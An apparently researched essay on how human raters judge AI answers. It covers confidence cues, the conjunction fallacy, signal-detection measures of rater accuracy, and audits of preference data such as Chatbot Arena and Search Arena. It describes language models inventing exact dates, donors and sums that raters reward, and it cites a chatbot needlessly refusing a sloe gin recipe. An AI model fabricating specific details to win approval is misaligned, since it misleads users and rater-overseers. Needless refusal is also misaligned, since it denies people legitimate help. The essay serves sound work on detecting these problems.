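An answer can convey confidence without words like "certainly". *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies with 2,784 participants, in which people often trusted a plain statement more than one that the speaker called certain. In one study, a man in a pub says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says he is certain that a different town is 50 miles away. Of the participants who read this version, 58% thought the first man was more confident. Answer C is just as plain, so a rater looking for boastful wording would find none.

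People don't necessarily penalize an honest answer for being less exact. Across 11 studies with 4,806 participants, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but did not dislike those who gave ranges or numerical probabilities. But Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite a 2011 study by Radzevick and Moore in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. A rater might therefore be satisfied with "spring 1911" when seeing it alone but prefer "14 April 1911" when comparing the two.

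### The Dr. Fox lecture

The best-known demonstration that a confident manner can hide a lack of content dates from the early 1970s. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" on how mathematical game theory applied to the education of physicians. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) reports that they filled the talk with contradictions and meaningless references, and that the actor delivered it with authority, warmth and humour. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists three audiences, two of 11 people and one of 33, most of them educators. Each audience gave more favourable than unfavourable responses, and nobody recognised the lecture as nonsense.

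The experiment had no comparison lecture. Over 90% of the audience said the talk had stimulated their thinking, but, as Walker notes in a commentary, the questionnaire had no question about whether they had understood it.

A later experiment varied content and delivery separately. According to its abstract, which Discover's *Boys and girls please open your textbooks to page 69* reproduces, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-question test. Ratings reflected how much the lecture covered only when the delivery was dull. Students who saw the lively versions did better on the test.

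*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), by Peer and Babad, replicated the high ratings but found that students did not believe they had learned anything. They rated the lecture highly because they had enjoyed it. The comparison with chatbots is loose, since a written answer lacks a lecturer's voice and smile. Still, a rater who only says which answer is better may also be reporting which one was more pleasant to read.

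### What each detail does to the odds

A detailed account can be wrong in more ways than a sparse one. For any two claims A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

P(B | A) is the chance that B is true if A is. It cannot exceed 1, so A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. If an answer contains five independent details, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such details, it is about 35%.

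Details are often related, for example because they come from the same record. If each of the five has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is between 50% and 90%, however they are related. It reaches 90% only if the details are all true or all false together. Invented details are usually much less likely to be true. If a model knows only that the library opened in spring 1911 and picks a day at random, it has a 1 in 92 chance of being right, and inventing a donor or a sum as well can lower the chance that everything is right.

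People often judge a detailed claim more probable than a simpler claim it contains, an error Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. In their most famous example, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail made the description fit Linda better but less likely to be true.

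The error can affect predictions too. Yaniv and Foster report that in 1993 Bar-Hillel and Neter asked people to predict from a description whether someone belonged to a narrow category, such as the physics department, or to the broader one containing it, natural sciences. People often chose the narrow category, even in a study where the broad one offered a higher expected payoff.

However, a rater who trusts a detailed answer more than a vague one isn't necessarily committing this fallacy. The rule applies to two statements judged on the same evidence, but a speaker's willingness to give an exact date may itself be evidence that they looked it up.

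### When detail is good evidence

The best defence of trusting detail is that an exact date does suggest knowledge if most speakers are honest or fear exposure. An honest person who doesn't know the day will usually say "spring" or "around 1911", while a dishonest person has to invent a plausible day and remember it, and may be caught out later. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* offers some support. It found that experts were more likely to use numbers when they wanted to communicate the truth, and words when they wanted to push people's beliefs in a particular direction. Its proposed explanation is that people may find it psychologically difficult to state a false number.

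More precise answers also tend to be more accurate when people are simply trying to answer. In Yaniv and Foster's three 1997 studies, the average correlation between the width of a person's ranges and the size of their errors was 0.71 to 0.82. Some of this correlation probably comes from the questions, since a mountain's height in feet leaves room for wider ranges and larger errors than a historical date does.

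Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, found a much weaker link. They showed 40 people 40 facts with four-digit answers, none ending in zero, and then tested them on 20. People tended to be more accurate when they rounded less, but the average correlation was only 0.22. The seven participants who never rounded had an average error of 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. The researchers concluded that these seven were filling in meaningless final digits when they didn't know the answer. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a listener who took their exact figures as a sign of knowledge would have been misled.

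A language model can behave like those seven participants. Writing "14 April" is no harder for it than writing "spring", and the prospect of meeting the rater again does not deter it. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose that half of all speakers know the library's opening date, and that 80% of those who know it state it exactly. The table varies how often speakers who don't know the date also give an exact one.

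| Speaker | Uninformed speakers who give an exact date | Chance that someone giving an exact date is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 5% | 94% |
| Model that often guesses | 40% | 67% |
| Model that guesses as readily as it reports | 80% | 50% |

When a model gives an exact date for a library's opening, a rater used to careful people will treat that date as 94% likely to be correct. The rater has no way to discover the mistake, because the next task arrives before anyone finds out when the library opened.

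The defence doesn't fail completely, because some models may give exact dates much more often when they have a source. For those models, the cue keeps some of its value. But a developer has to test the model with and without sources to find out how large the difference is, since raters' experience of other people can't tell them. Precision also makes an answer easier to refute, though this helps only raters who check. A local newspaper from April 1911 could disprove the date in answer C, whereas almost no document could disprove "the early twentieth century".

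## Measuring whether raters can tell

Raters seldom learn how often an invented date has fooled them, but the people running the rating task can find out. They give raters answers already known to be grounded or fabricated, then count how many fabricated answers the raters flag and how many grounded ones they flag by mistake.

### Building matched pairs

The designer starts with grounded answers and pairs each with a version in which one claim is changed to something the sources don't support. Answer A about the town library ("It opened in spring 1911, and public subscription paid for it") could become "It opened in spring 1911, and a local mill owner paid for it." The two versions match in length, tone and confidence, and differ only in who paid. Answer C would be a poor partner for A, because a rater could pick it out by flagging whichever answer has more numbers. To test raters on invented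 dates, the designer needs some questions whose sources give the exact day, so that exact dates are as common in grounded answers as in fabricated ones.

Grounded and fabricated answers need to be matched for style because people treat bad writing as a sign of bad facts. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of people who had come across hallucinations (false or invented statements by a model) named poor content quality as the main giveaway. The opposite mistake is also common. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors. A test that pairs clumsy fabrications with polished grounded answers therefore measures raters' taste in prose. Some real fabrications are clumsy, so a matched test may understate how well raters do at work. To measure their everyday performance, a developer can run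 a second test on unedited answers and compare the results.

Next, the designer removes every label that shows an answer's source. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people read news comments with and without logical fallacies. Different groups saw the same comments with different labels, such as human-written or AI-written, and the labels biased their judgments of the arguments. A computer should also shuffle the order of the questions and, where raters see two answers together, the order of the answers.

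The designer then chooses between two formats. In a yes/no test, the rater sees one answer and says whether it is fabricated, which resembles an overseer's decision. No rater should see both versions of an answer, since the contrast would reveal which claim the designer had changed. In a forced-choice test, the rater sees both versions and says which is fabricated. This resembles the comparisons that produce preference data, and raters who are reluctant to call an answer fabricated can't lower their scores by accepting everything. But forced choice can't measure that reluctance, and it shows the rater where the answers differ. In either format, the designer has to ask about support, because a rater asked which answer is better may reasonably choose on other grounds.

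### Working out d′ and c

Let H be the share of fabricated answers that a rater flags, and F the share of grounded answers that the same rater flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, assumes that each answer arouses some amount of suspicion and that the rater flags any answer above a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of answer, and the two curves are equally wide, then:

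d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two curves, so a rater with a d′ of 0 can't tell the answers apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the curves, positive for a rater who is reluctant to flag answers and negative for one who flags them readily.

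| | Eager rater | Reluctant rater |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers flagged (H) | 60% | 30% |
| Grounded answers flagged (F) | 40% | 10% |
| d′ | 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51 | −0.524 − (−1.282) = 0.76 |
| c | 0 | 0.90 |
| Correct judgements, with equal numbers of each kind | 60% | 60% |
| Expected score in forced choice | 64% | 70% |

The eager rater catches twice as many fabrications, but the reluctant rater discriminates better. If the reluctant rater moved their threshold to the midpoint, they would catch about 65% of fabrications and wrongly flag about 35% of grounded answers, beating the eager rater on both counts. Percentage correct does not show this difference, since both score 60%. It also depends on the share of answers that are fabricated. If only one answer in ten were fabricated, the reluctant rater would be right 84% of the time and the eager rater still 60%.

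The last row uses the forced-choice conversion, d′ = √2 × z(share correct). A designer can use it to compare results from the two formats, as long as the bell curves are a fair description.

Small tests need a correction because a rater who flags none of 20 grounded answers has an F of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total. That turns 0 out of 20 into 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%. It also excluded "not sure" responses from the calculation and reported them separately. Comparisons between studies also depend on what counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit, whereas here a hit is flagging a fabrication. Switching between these definitions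 leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

### Medical answers that differ by a word

Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MEDFABRIC*, applied matched pairs to medicine. They began with MedHallu, a collection that pairs true answers written by people with false ones written by a language model. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 88% accuracy without any medical knowledge, using only the words and two-word phrases in each answer.

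To remove this shortcut, the researchers had the model GPT-4o rewrite the human answers in its own style. GPT-4o then introduced one factual error into each, with the source passage and the correct answer in front of it. In one pair, a finding about increased mortality applied to trauma patients "with" head injuries in the true version and "without" them in the fabricated one. A filter aimed to discard fabrications that had drifted too far from the original wording. A model judge then read each pair, and the fabrication stayed in only if the judge wrongly preferred it. The result was 646 pairs, and the median pair scores 0.95 out of 1 for shared wording. On these answers, the word-based classifier was right only 31% of the time. (Scoring below 50% probably doesn't reveal a new cue. A classifier that has learned from one answer in a pair will tend to give its near-identical partner the same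 label, which is wrong.)

Most of the scores in the study are macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of answers given the label that deserved it with the share of deserving answers that received it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "true" and "fabricated". Random guessing scores about 50% on this benchmark, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.3%.

Two models judged single answers with different kinds of evidence:

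| Evidence given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| The right passage | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| The passage a simple search found | 89.5% | 68.2% |
| None | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| A wrong passage | 47.2% | 35.0% |

The abstract's figures for a strong model's fall, from 91% to 35%, come from different models. GPT-4o fell to 47%, and only the small model fell far below chance. Both models did worse with a wrong passage than with none. Even with the right passage, BioMistral-7B, a model trained on medical text, reached only 40.2%.

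Three people with biomedical training judged 120 of the pairs. They saw the question, an evidence passage and both answers in random order, with the differing words highlighted. Individually they scored 55.0%, 54.2% and 57.5%, and their majority vote scored 53.3%. The abstract calls them "expert clinicians", but the study establishes only their biomedical background, and under its limitations it recommends repeating the work with licensed clinicians.

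Kwok and colleagues say in one place that annotators marked which answer in each pair was fabricated, but the instructions given to annotators asked them to judge each answer separately and allowed "Unsure". The scores fit the first description, a forced choice, because the majority vote's 53.3% is 64 of 120 pairs and the three individual scores also match whole numbers of pairs. If the task was a forced choice, the majority vote has a d′ of about 0.12. With 120 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine points, so the true score could be between 44% and 62%.

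The annotators agreed with each other far more than with the facts. Their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.42. If three people were each right 55% of the time and made independent mistakes, their kappa would be close to 0, and their majority vote would usually be more accurate than any of them. Here the majority vote was less accurate than any individual annotator. The annotators seem to have relied on the same cues, which often led them to the same wrong answer, so hiring more of them would have helped little, and keeping only the ratings they agreed on would have preserved many of the mistakes.

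The difficulty filter may explain part of this. A model judge had already picked every fabrication over the true answer, and if people respond to similar cues, the filter selected the pairs most likely to fool them too. The 53.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often trained people would catch ordinary errors in medical answers. Two other model judges also did poorly, largely on the same pairs, which suggests that the pairs are hard for models in general but doesn't show that they are typical of errors in medical answers.

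The researchers attribute the human score to passages that often lacked the fact needed to expose the fabrication. Yet GPT-4o scored 89.5% using passages from a search. If the annotators had the same passages, they had the disproof in most cases and missed it. If they had shorter extracts, comparing their score with GPT-4o's is unfair. Either way, the study does not support its claim that the human score is a ceiling for anyone working from a passage.

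After the annotators finished, the researchers checked the 73 disputed pairs against the full source documents. They confirmed that 85.8% of the 120 fabrications contained a real factual error. Most of the others added a plausible claim that the evidence neither stated nor contradicted. Excluding all the pairs without a confirmed error raises the majority vote's accuracy from 53.3% to 58.5%, or a d′ of about 0.30. The appendix counts 106 pairs in this subset, although 85.8% of 120 is 103. If 106 is right, the majority vote was correct on 62 of those pairs but on only two of the 14 excluded ones, where guessing would give about seven.

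Those 14 pairs matter most for studying specific-sounding fabrication, because the date and the £2,400 in answer C are also added claims without support. Raters had to judge whether an answer "contains a factual error", and they may not have counted a claim as an error if nothing contradicted it. Having them judge whether the source supports each claim would test for fabrication directly.

Some edits were harder to catch than others, but this was measured with a model that had access to evidence, not with people. The model caught 59% of the fabrications that flipped a negation, 66% of those that swapped a name or term, and 76% of those that changed a number or dose. It also caught 82% of reversed directions, such as "higher" for "lower", but the benchmark contains only about 17 of them. With about 70 negation flips, the gap between negations and swapped terms could be chance, but the gap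 between negations and numbers probably isn't. The number of words changed made no difference to how often the model caught an edit.

The researchers also tried having a model abstain when its evidence looked weak. They gave it the right passage half the time and a wrong one otherwise, then measured how many distinctive words the question and passage shared. When the model judged only the half of the cases with the most overlap, its score rose from 61.0% to 74.2%, and 99% of those cases had the right passage. But the wrong passages were easy to spot, because their average similarity was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right ones. A passage about the same drug in a different group of patients would be much harder to screen out. The scheme also sends the other half of the cases to human reviewers, who would need more evidence than the kind of passage the three annotators had when they scored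 53%.

### How people do on general questions

An older experiment shows why c should be reported alongside d′. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had ChatGPT answer 54 general questions correctly, then write two false versions of each answer, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious fabrication. Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, and never saw the same question twice. About half saw a warning with every answer that it might be inaccurate. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published group rates, with "unsure" counted as not flagging.

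| Fabrication | Warning | Fabricated answers flagged | Genuine answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | No | 25.3% | 8.6% | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Subtle | Yes | 31.8% | 8.0% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Obvious | No | 48.4% | 8.6% | 1.32 | 0.70 |
| Obvious | Yes | 57.4% | 8.0% | 1.59 | 0.61 |

Without the warning, participants in Nahar and colleagues' study could tell fabricated answers from genuine ones to some extent. They flagged subtle fabrications about three times as often as genuine answers, whereas someone flagging at random would flag both at the same rate. Nahar and colleagues describe detection as at or below chance because participants caught only 25% of subtle fabrications and 48% of obvious ones, but those rates were low because participants were very reluctant to flag anything.

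The warning raised d′ without making people flag more genuine answers, which is better than one would expect from general suspicion. But the fabrications weren't matched for style, so warned readers had cues to notice. When ChatGPT was asked what colour the sun looks from space, its subtle fabrication began with "Surprisingly" and said pale violet, while its obvious one described the colour as a closely guarded secret of space agencies. With matched answers, a warning might only make raters flag more of everything. The warning also didn't significantly change what people clicked "like" on. With or without it, they liked about half of the subtle fabrications.

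*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with newer models, suggests that subtle fabrications have become more convincing. It used answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 and analysed ratings from 560 people. Participants who saw neither a warning nor search results rated genuine answers 3.98 out of 5 for accuracy and subtle fabrications 3.66. In the earlier experiment, the ratings were 3.97 and 3.27, so the gap shrank by more than half. The follow-up also used different prompts to produce the fabrications, which may account for some of the difference. Among participants who saw search results, the gap was roughly twice as large as among those who saw neither.

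Both experiments used answers that a model had made false on request. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used the models' own mistakes. In the main experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

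They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Under the bell-curve assumption, these scores correspond to a d′ of 0.32 to 0.37 for people and 0.94 to 1.10 for the models. Participants mostly lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions for themselves. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than the model was.

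In a second experiment, people trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and short ones more than a bare "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations did not improve discrimination, however, as the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Discrimination did improve when Steyvers and colleagues simulated better-matched explanations by selecting the judgements in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") happened to match the model's internal confidence.

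The result is encouraging, but a model's confidence is a rough guide to whether its answer is correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of model confidence at 0.70 to 0.85 across studies of realistic factual questions. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The paper also distinguishes discrimination, which is how well correct answers are separated from incorrect ones, from calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match the overall rate of success. If 75% of a model's answers are correct, a rater who gives every answer a 75% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are correct.

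### Raters who have what they need

People do much better when they have the evidence and the comparison is simple. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, followed by a sentence about it from an image-describing model. The true and false sentences came from the same model responses, which helped match their style. Participants judged 84.3% of the sentences correctly, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2 if they made both kinds of mistake equally often. Recordings of brain activity showed stronger early responses to false words that people caught than to those they missed. In at least some of the misses, then, people may not have noticed anything wrong, and changing their threshold for calling a sentence false would not fix that.

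In a reasoning task, raters often missed errors even when they had the evidence to catch them. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with step-by-step answers from GPT-5. The researchers had reversed the conclusion of seven answers but left the reasoning unchanged, so a careful reader could have spotted the contradiction without outside knowledge. Participants rejected between 25% and 54% of the faulty answers, depending on length, and accepted 71% to 81% of the sound ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.0 for medium-length answers, 0.3 for long ones and slightly below 0 for short ones. With only 15 questions spread over three lengths, these differences may come from the questions rather than the length of the answers.

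Expertise also helps. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, junior radiologists caught 80% of the errors in radiology reports, senior radiologists 78%, other doctors 66%, and people without medical training 38%. The language model DeepSeek-R1 caught 83%. Without false-alarm rates, we can't tell how much of the gap between groups comes from telling errors from correct text and how much from flagging more text overall.

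### Planting known answers in live work

A test at the start of a project measures how raters perform when they know they are being tested. To measure how they perform during routine work, a project can hide answers already known to be grounded or fabricated among the live ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, describes X-ray machines that insert artificial pictures of threats into routine screening. The screener gets a message after catching or missing one, and also after raising an alarm when the machine has inserted nothing.

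For model answers, the designer starts with a real grounded answer and its source, then changes a single claim in the answer. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which planted errors in research manuscripts to test AI reviewers, used several kinds of change that would be useful here. It changed numbers (a "2.25×" speed-up became "2.5×"), strengthened claims ("performs comparably to" became "consistently surpasses all") and reversed conclusions. A project on specific-sounding fabrication should also add details the source lacks, such as an exact day where the source gives only a season. A second person then checks that the source does not support the new claim, since about one in seven of the sampled medical fabrications turned out to be doubtful.

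Raters may be able to spot planted errors from the wording alone. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, had people rate how naturally 50 planted contradictions read, and they gave lower marks for how well the altered text flowed. Airports have the same problem with inserted images that look unrealistic or vary widely in difficulty. An easy safeguard, used on the medical pairs, is to train a simple classifier on wording alone and, if it can pick out the planted fabrications, to assume that raters can too.

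If the project plants only fabrications, it can measure only a catch rate, and a rater can get a perfect catch rate by flagging everything. Hofer and Schwaninger noted that many assessments of screeners relied on this figure. The project therefore needs to plant grounded answers too. It should also remove planted items from the preference data, or record the known verdict in place of the rater's.

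The number needed depends on the decision being made. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a rater like the eager rater, who flags 60% of fabricated answers and 40% of grounded ones.

| Planted items of each kind, per rater | Margin on the catch rate | Margin on d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | ±0.79 |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±0.50 |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±0.35 |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±0.25 |
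| 500 | ±4 points | ±0.16 |

With 20 fabricated and 20 grounded answers, a d′ of 0.51 is indistinguishable from guessing. With 50 of each, the margin of error is about as large as the d′ itself, so 100 of each is a more sensible minimum for judging one person. Someone who rates 2,000 answers a month would reach that in one month if 5% of the answers were planted fabrications and another 5% were planted grounded answers. Ranking raters takes far more answers, nearly 500 of each per person to separate the eager rater from the reluctant one, whose d′ values differ by only 0.25. A project can judge a whole team much sooner by pooling results. Twenty raters who each see ten of each kind supply 200 judgements of each, but they should see different items so that a few unusually easy ones don't decide the result.

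Every planted answer takes the place of one the project wanted rated. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, using tasks such as estimating prices. Including more control questions with known answers makes it easier to score workers and correct for their biases, but leaves less effort for the questions whose answers are unknown.

A project can avoid the cost by comparing raters with one another. Ipeirotis (2011) described a method that starts from the majority's labels, estimates each worker's error rates, reweights the votes and repeats. It identified a worker who had put almost every website in category G, including 99.2% of those that belonged in category X. But the method depends on the majority usually being right, which is unlikely when no rater has the source. The same worker also shows that d′ can mislead on its own. They labelled 0.847%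 of the X sites and 0.053% of the G sites as X, which gives a d′ of 0.89, better than either rater in the worked example. Their c of 2.8 shows a strong bias towards answering G.

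## What raters reward when they compare answers

In a detection test, raters look for the fabricated answer, but in the tasks that produce preference data, they usually choose the answer they think is better. One rater might choose answer C about the town library (14 April 1911, £2,400, a mill owner) because nothing in it looked wrong. Another might suspect that the model made up the date but choose C anyway because it was fuller or more pleasant to read. Both choices are recorded in the preference data as the same win for C.

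These two raters need different kinds of help. Suppose a fabricated answer competes with a grounded one. Let q be the chance that the rater notices the fabrication, k the chance that a rater who has noticed it still chooses that answer, and u the chance that a rater who hasn't noticed it does so. Then:

P(fabricated answer wins) = q × k + (1 − q) × u

Suppose raters notice the problem 30% of the time (q), and the fabricated answer wins 20% of the time when they notice (k) and 70% when they don't (u). The fabricated answer then wins 55% of the time overall. If giving raters a source raised q to 80%, that would fall to 30%. But if k were also 70%, the fabricated answer would win 70% of the time with or without the source.

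### Choosing a known falsehood

Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, measured something close to k. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and showed each person five pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know. The instructions explained that one answer in each pair included a statement that ChatGPT might not know, while the other contained false information. Participants chose one answer from each pair.

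A separate experiment compared a plain answer with a version of the same answer that had true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. The researchers then repeated both experiments with new participants, who had to say after each choice whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true. Anyone who got this wrong waited 30 seconds before trying again.

| Options | Truth question after each choice | Participants | Result |
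|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood or admission of ignorance | No | 71 | 70% of choices went to the falsehood |
| Falsehood or admission of ignorance | Yes | 80 | 68% went to the falsehood |
| Unmarked or marked answer | No | 74 | 60% went to the unmarked answer |
| Unmarked or marked answer | Yes | 75 | 51% went to the unmarked answer |

The four experiments had 300 participants in total, but only 71 of them produced the headline figure of about 70%. (The paper's breakdown by gender swaps the labels for this experiment, which would reverse the result. The main text, the abstract and the 80-person repeat all point to a preference for the falsehood.)

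The truth question came after each choice, so nobody had to judge truth before choosing. The question could only affect later pairs, when people knew that it and a possible delay were coming. It made almost no difference to the preference for falsehoods. It may have made people more willing to accept the markings, but each person made five choices, and Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues analysed these as if they came from five different people. If each participant is counted only once, the drop from 60% to 51% could easily be chance, but the 70% would still be clearly above half.

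Most participants seem to have understood what they were choosing. Those who picked a falsehood judged the sentence from it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If we count only choices followed by a correct judgement, participants still picked the falsehood 66% of the time.

The participants' comments suggest the opposite. They rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some wrote that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted not knowing something. But they didn't need the answers for anything, and the whole task took about three minutes, so their preferences may have reflected little more than which text looked better. Several described the unmarked version as neater.

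In every comparison, the alternative to the falsehood was also an admission of ignorance, like answer D about the library ("I don't know"). Participants never saw an answer that was both true and informative, like A, so the 70% can't be used as k when a rater compares C with A. A person might reasonably find a wrong answer more interesting than no answer but still reject it when a correct one is available.

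### How to audit a preference dataset

A developer who already has thousands of comparisons can estimate what raters rewarded without running a new experiment. The auditor draws a sample of pairs, splits each answer into claims, marks which claims are specific and checks every claim against the source. The auditor needs the source even if the raters never had it, because otherwise the audit will miss the same fabrications they did. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the raters' choices:

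log-odds that answer 1 wins = b₁ × (n₁ − n₂) + b₂ × (s₁ − s₂)

Here n is the number of specific claims in an answer, and s is the share of all its claims that the source supports. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with n and s in place of the reward model's score, so log-odds of 1 again mean about a 73% chance of winning.

Suppose an audit finds that each specific claim adds 0.10 and that full support adds 1.5 compared with no support. These weights and the two answers below are invented.

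| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 12 | 3 |
| Specific claims | 11 | 3 |
| Supported claims | 6 | 3 |
| Credit for specific claims | 11 × 0.10 = 1.10 | 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Credit for support | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.50 |
| Total | 1.85 | 1.80 |

The difference of 0.05 gives the long answer a 51% chance of winning, even though half its claims are unsupported and the short answer has no unsupported claims. These raters value going from no support to full support as much as 15 specific claims, but an answer can make up for poor support by being long enough.

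Because support is measured as a share, each fabricated detail added to the short answer lowers that share less than the one before. The first reduces it from 100% to 75%, which subtracts 0.375 from the score, while the extra detail adds only 0.10. The fifth subtracts 0.08, so it and every later one raise the score overall. This pattern comes from the formula and may not describe real raters.

An auditor can avoid the problem by counting supported and unsupported specific claims separately and giving each count its own weight in the regression. A positive weight on unsupported claims then means that, among answers with the same number of supported claims, those with more fabrications tended to win. The regression should also include length, formatting, tone and whether the answer declined to help, since a fabricated claim makes an answer longer as well as less accurate.

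The audit needs more pairs of answers if it also controls for length. Suppose that the difference in specific claims between paired answers has a standard deviation of four and that most choices are fairly close. Without controlling for length, an auditor needs roughly 200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a weight of 0.10 on specific claims. If length and the number of specific claims have a correlation of 0.9, controlling for length raises the requirement to about 1,000 pairs, because few answers are high in one and low in the other.

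### Errors, length and citations in real votes

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a broader audit of this kind. It uses about 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The researchers compared the replies on 29 properties. They measured length in words and used GPT-4-Turbo to assess the rest, such as friendliness and the number of errors at three levels of severity. They then used a regression to estimate how often a reply would win if it did better on one property and equally well on all the others.

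| Property on which the reply does better | Chosen by people | Chosen by GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

People penalized severe errors but were almost indifferent to less severe ones. On knowledge questions, they most rewarded having fewer severe errors, followed by length and then relevance.

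The comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo because the same model identified the errors and judged the replies. If it mistook a correct statement for an error, it would probably penalize that statement as a judge too, while the human voters would appear not to care about errors. Four of the researchers checked the errors it had listed and agreed with 85% of them. Li and colleagues also left out replies that GPT-4-Turbo marked as ones it couldn't reliably check for errors, such as those about matters beyond its training data. This rule would exclude errors such as an invented opening date for a small library.

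People also disliked replies that admitted a model's limits. This was among the three least popular properties in every kind of conversation for which the main text gives a ranking, including advice, creative writing and knowledge questions. Their dislike is easy to defend, because a user who asks a reasonable question and gets no answer has received nothing useful, and chatbots of that period often declined without good reason. One 2023 model, asked how to make sloe gin, warned that making it at home might be illegal and advised against it.

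When raters vote against "I don't know", the data doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. The developer can often tell, because it knows whether the model had a source. An audit should therefore estimate one weight for "I don't know" when the model could have answered and another for when it couldn't.

Li and colleagues wrote their list of properties by hand, so their audit could miss any property they didn't think to include. They suggested that later work could find properties automatically. *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson (2025), cited in *From Weights to Words* (2026), learns interpretable descriptions of preference data.

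*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to checking the evidence itself. It collected 12,652 votes on replies from models that could search the web and cite what they found. Users favoured longer replies (a weight of 0.33 on a normalized scale) and replies with more citations (0.21). The weight on length was about half as large for questions that asked for a fact.

For around 800 conversations, a language model then split the replies into claims and checked whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27. Being one unit ahead on either count gives a reply about a 57% chance of winning. The weight on contradicting citations was not statistically significant, but if such citations were rare, the study could have missed a real penalty.

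Users therefore gave almost as much credit for a citation that didn't support the claim as for one that did. The unsupportive citations still differ from the invented donor in answer C, which signalled research that nobody did. The models in this study had searched, and some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic or supported a slightly different claim. The votes also don't show whether users opened the links. A user who never opened one would reward both kinds of citation equally, even if they cared about evidence.

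### Why a weight is not a cause

All these weights are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues say about theirs. Replies that cited Wikipedia tended to lose, with a weight of −0.07. When the researchers read some of the losing replies, they found that the cited articles were too broad for the question or out of date on topics such as sports news. Users may have been rejecting poor answers rather than Wikipedia itself. Similarly, a positive weight on specific claims may partly reflect better research, clearer explanations or fuller coverage, which often come with detail.

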